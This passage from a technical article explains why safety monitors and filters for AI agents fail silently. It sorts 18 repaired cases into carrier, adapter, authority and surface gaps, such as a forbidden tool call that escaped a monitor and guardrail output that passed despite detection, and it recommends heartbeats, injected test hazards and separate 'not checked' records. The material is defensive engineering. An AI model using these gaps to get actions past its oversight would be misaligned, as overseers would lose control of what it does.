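6. The repaired version corrected that same failure.

Eighteen cases in 11 groups of projects met all six criteria. Fourteen were at enforcement points, where the software should have blocked, changed or interrupted something. Of the other four, three deprived a later safety check of evidence and one hid evidence from a monitoring channel. Nine cases affected checks that already applied to the path, and eight arose because developers had not extended a policy to a new kind of input. Liao put the remaining case in neither group.

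The cases fall into four families:

| Family | What went wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence was in a part of the data that the monitor did not use | A forbidden tool call inside a message lacked the label "pending", so the software discarded the violation | 5 |
| Adapter | A detector's result did not lead to an action | NeMo Guardrails allowed output that its detector had matched | 5 |
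| Authority | Two records described one event, and the monitor used the wrong one | Harmless text accompanied a forbidden tool call | 4 |
| Surface | A new kind of input or output bypassed the check | The software added images after the monitor had inspected the text | 4 |

In five representative cases, the old versions passed ordinary functional tests. Checking only whether the marker reached the monitor also missed the NeMo fault, because detection had worked. A withholding test therefore needs a second test alongside it that supplies a known hazard and checks that the action is blocked.

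The study cannot show how common these failures are. Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, and they could include only faults that someone had repaired. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed case. A later review of 300 recently closed proposals for code changes found one, with three more still under investigation. The study also doesn't establish that any of the 18 checks worked in an earlier version, so it isn't evidence that updates broke them.

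### Making silence informative in operation

A filter that passes its tests can lose a sensor the next day. Its operators need continuing evidence that silence means "no hazard found".

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a component is running, like the status messages from the acid and bleach pumps. If a heartbeat is late, a separate program should raise an alarm, and the filter should stop treating missing data from that component as permission. The program has to be separate because a component that has stopped running can't report its own failure. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators got no warning that their alarm system had failed.

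A heartbeat doesn't prove that a component can detect anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 silent failures in one personal-assistant system, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Sixty-seven of the system's automatic checks had been running on empty text for months. Wu's remedy was to break the system deliberately and confirm that each guard responded.

Scheduled test hazards check the filter during normal operation. For the database filter, a program could regularly ask to delete a worthless database tagged "production". The request should follow the same path as real ones, and an alarm should sound if the filter permits it. If a detector fails at a random moment every 100 days on average and is tested daily, each failure lasts about 12 hours before a test exposes it, so the detector is not working 0.5% of the time. Hourly tests cut this to about 0.02%. Both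 figures assume that the test always exposes the failure and that someone repairs it at once.

Sensors can also check themselves against a known reference. A corridor camera can look for a painted mark on the far wall, and a laser scanner can measure its distance to a fixed post. If the mark or post disappears, the sensor's view is no longer reliable. But a camera can detect the mark on the wall and still have a blind spot near the floor, so the checks need to cover the area where a hazard could be.

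Data services need similar checks. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found that 11 of 15 public research services sometimes reported success without answering the request they received. Some ignored a misspelled search condition. Others returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error, so a filter could miss an incident note.

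Extra queries can reveal some of these faults. Suppose a catalogue lists 300 blood samples, 120 of them frozen. The counts of frozen and unfrozen samples should add up to 300. If the service ignores the condition "frozen", it returns 300 for both queries. A single answer of 300 would look normal, but the total of 600 reveals the fault.

Without protection, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with faults. Adding a warning to results that failed a check lowered this only to 70.1%. Withholding those results lowered it to 1.7%, mostly because the models then responded that they could not determine the answer. A filter should likewise withhold a clearance that fails its check instead of passing it on with a warning.

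Clearances, like completeness statements, need expiry times. The filter should check these immediately before the action, because a clearance may expire while a request waits in a queue. Tests should include both unexpired and expired clearances. Ferrando tried 35 combinations of ages for an approval and a saved backup state, and the monitor permitted the action only when both were within their limits.

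Finally, the filter's records should separate "checked and clear" from "not checked". For a legal hold, the first might look like this:

```
status:      checked, no hold found
source:      hold register, complete to 14:05
expires:     14:35
last test:   13:50, test hold detected
```

If the register is unavailable, the record should say so:

```
status:      not checked
reason:      no answer from hold register
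```

Managers should receive separate totals for checked and unchecked actions. They can see where to look from "9,200 checked and clear, 800 not checked", whereas the more reassuring "No hazards found in 10,000 actions" hides the 800 that were not checked. Separate totals could also have drawn attention to the contractor exchanges on which Anthropic's classifiers did not run.

Outsiders who rely on such a record may want proof that the check took place. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how to prove that a particular guard ran on a response. According to its limitations section, the guard can still make mistakes, and a malicious developer can try to trick it. The proof therefore supports labelling a response "checked", but whether the response can be labelled "clear" still depends on the guard's miss rate.

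### What passing proves

If a predictable filter passes all 81 tests, this version gives the expected verdict for those combinations with the particular faults used. That is good evidence that, within the tested range, removing data will not make the filter more permissive. The tests provide little evidence about how it handles false data that look valid, or an input missing from the tester's list. The team should repeat the tests after each software update, because an update can change how evidence passes through the system.

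Passing also doesn't show that a filter can handle hazards nobody thought to inject. When Dip and colleagues tried new types of fault, their system reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults still passed its checks. In Wu's review of 15 incidents, the existing audit rules had prevented none, partly because Wu studied only failures that automatic checks had missed. Rules added afterwards could block a repeat of 87%. The incidents still show how a system can pass thousands of checks and fail in a way that none of them covers.

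Testers can add faults from accident reports and published catalogues, and ask someone outside the design team to suggest more. In Wu's study, people found about 70% of the failures by looking at the system's output, so teams should also have someone regularly compare what the filter permitted with what happened next.
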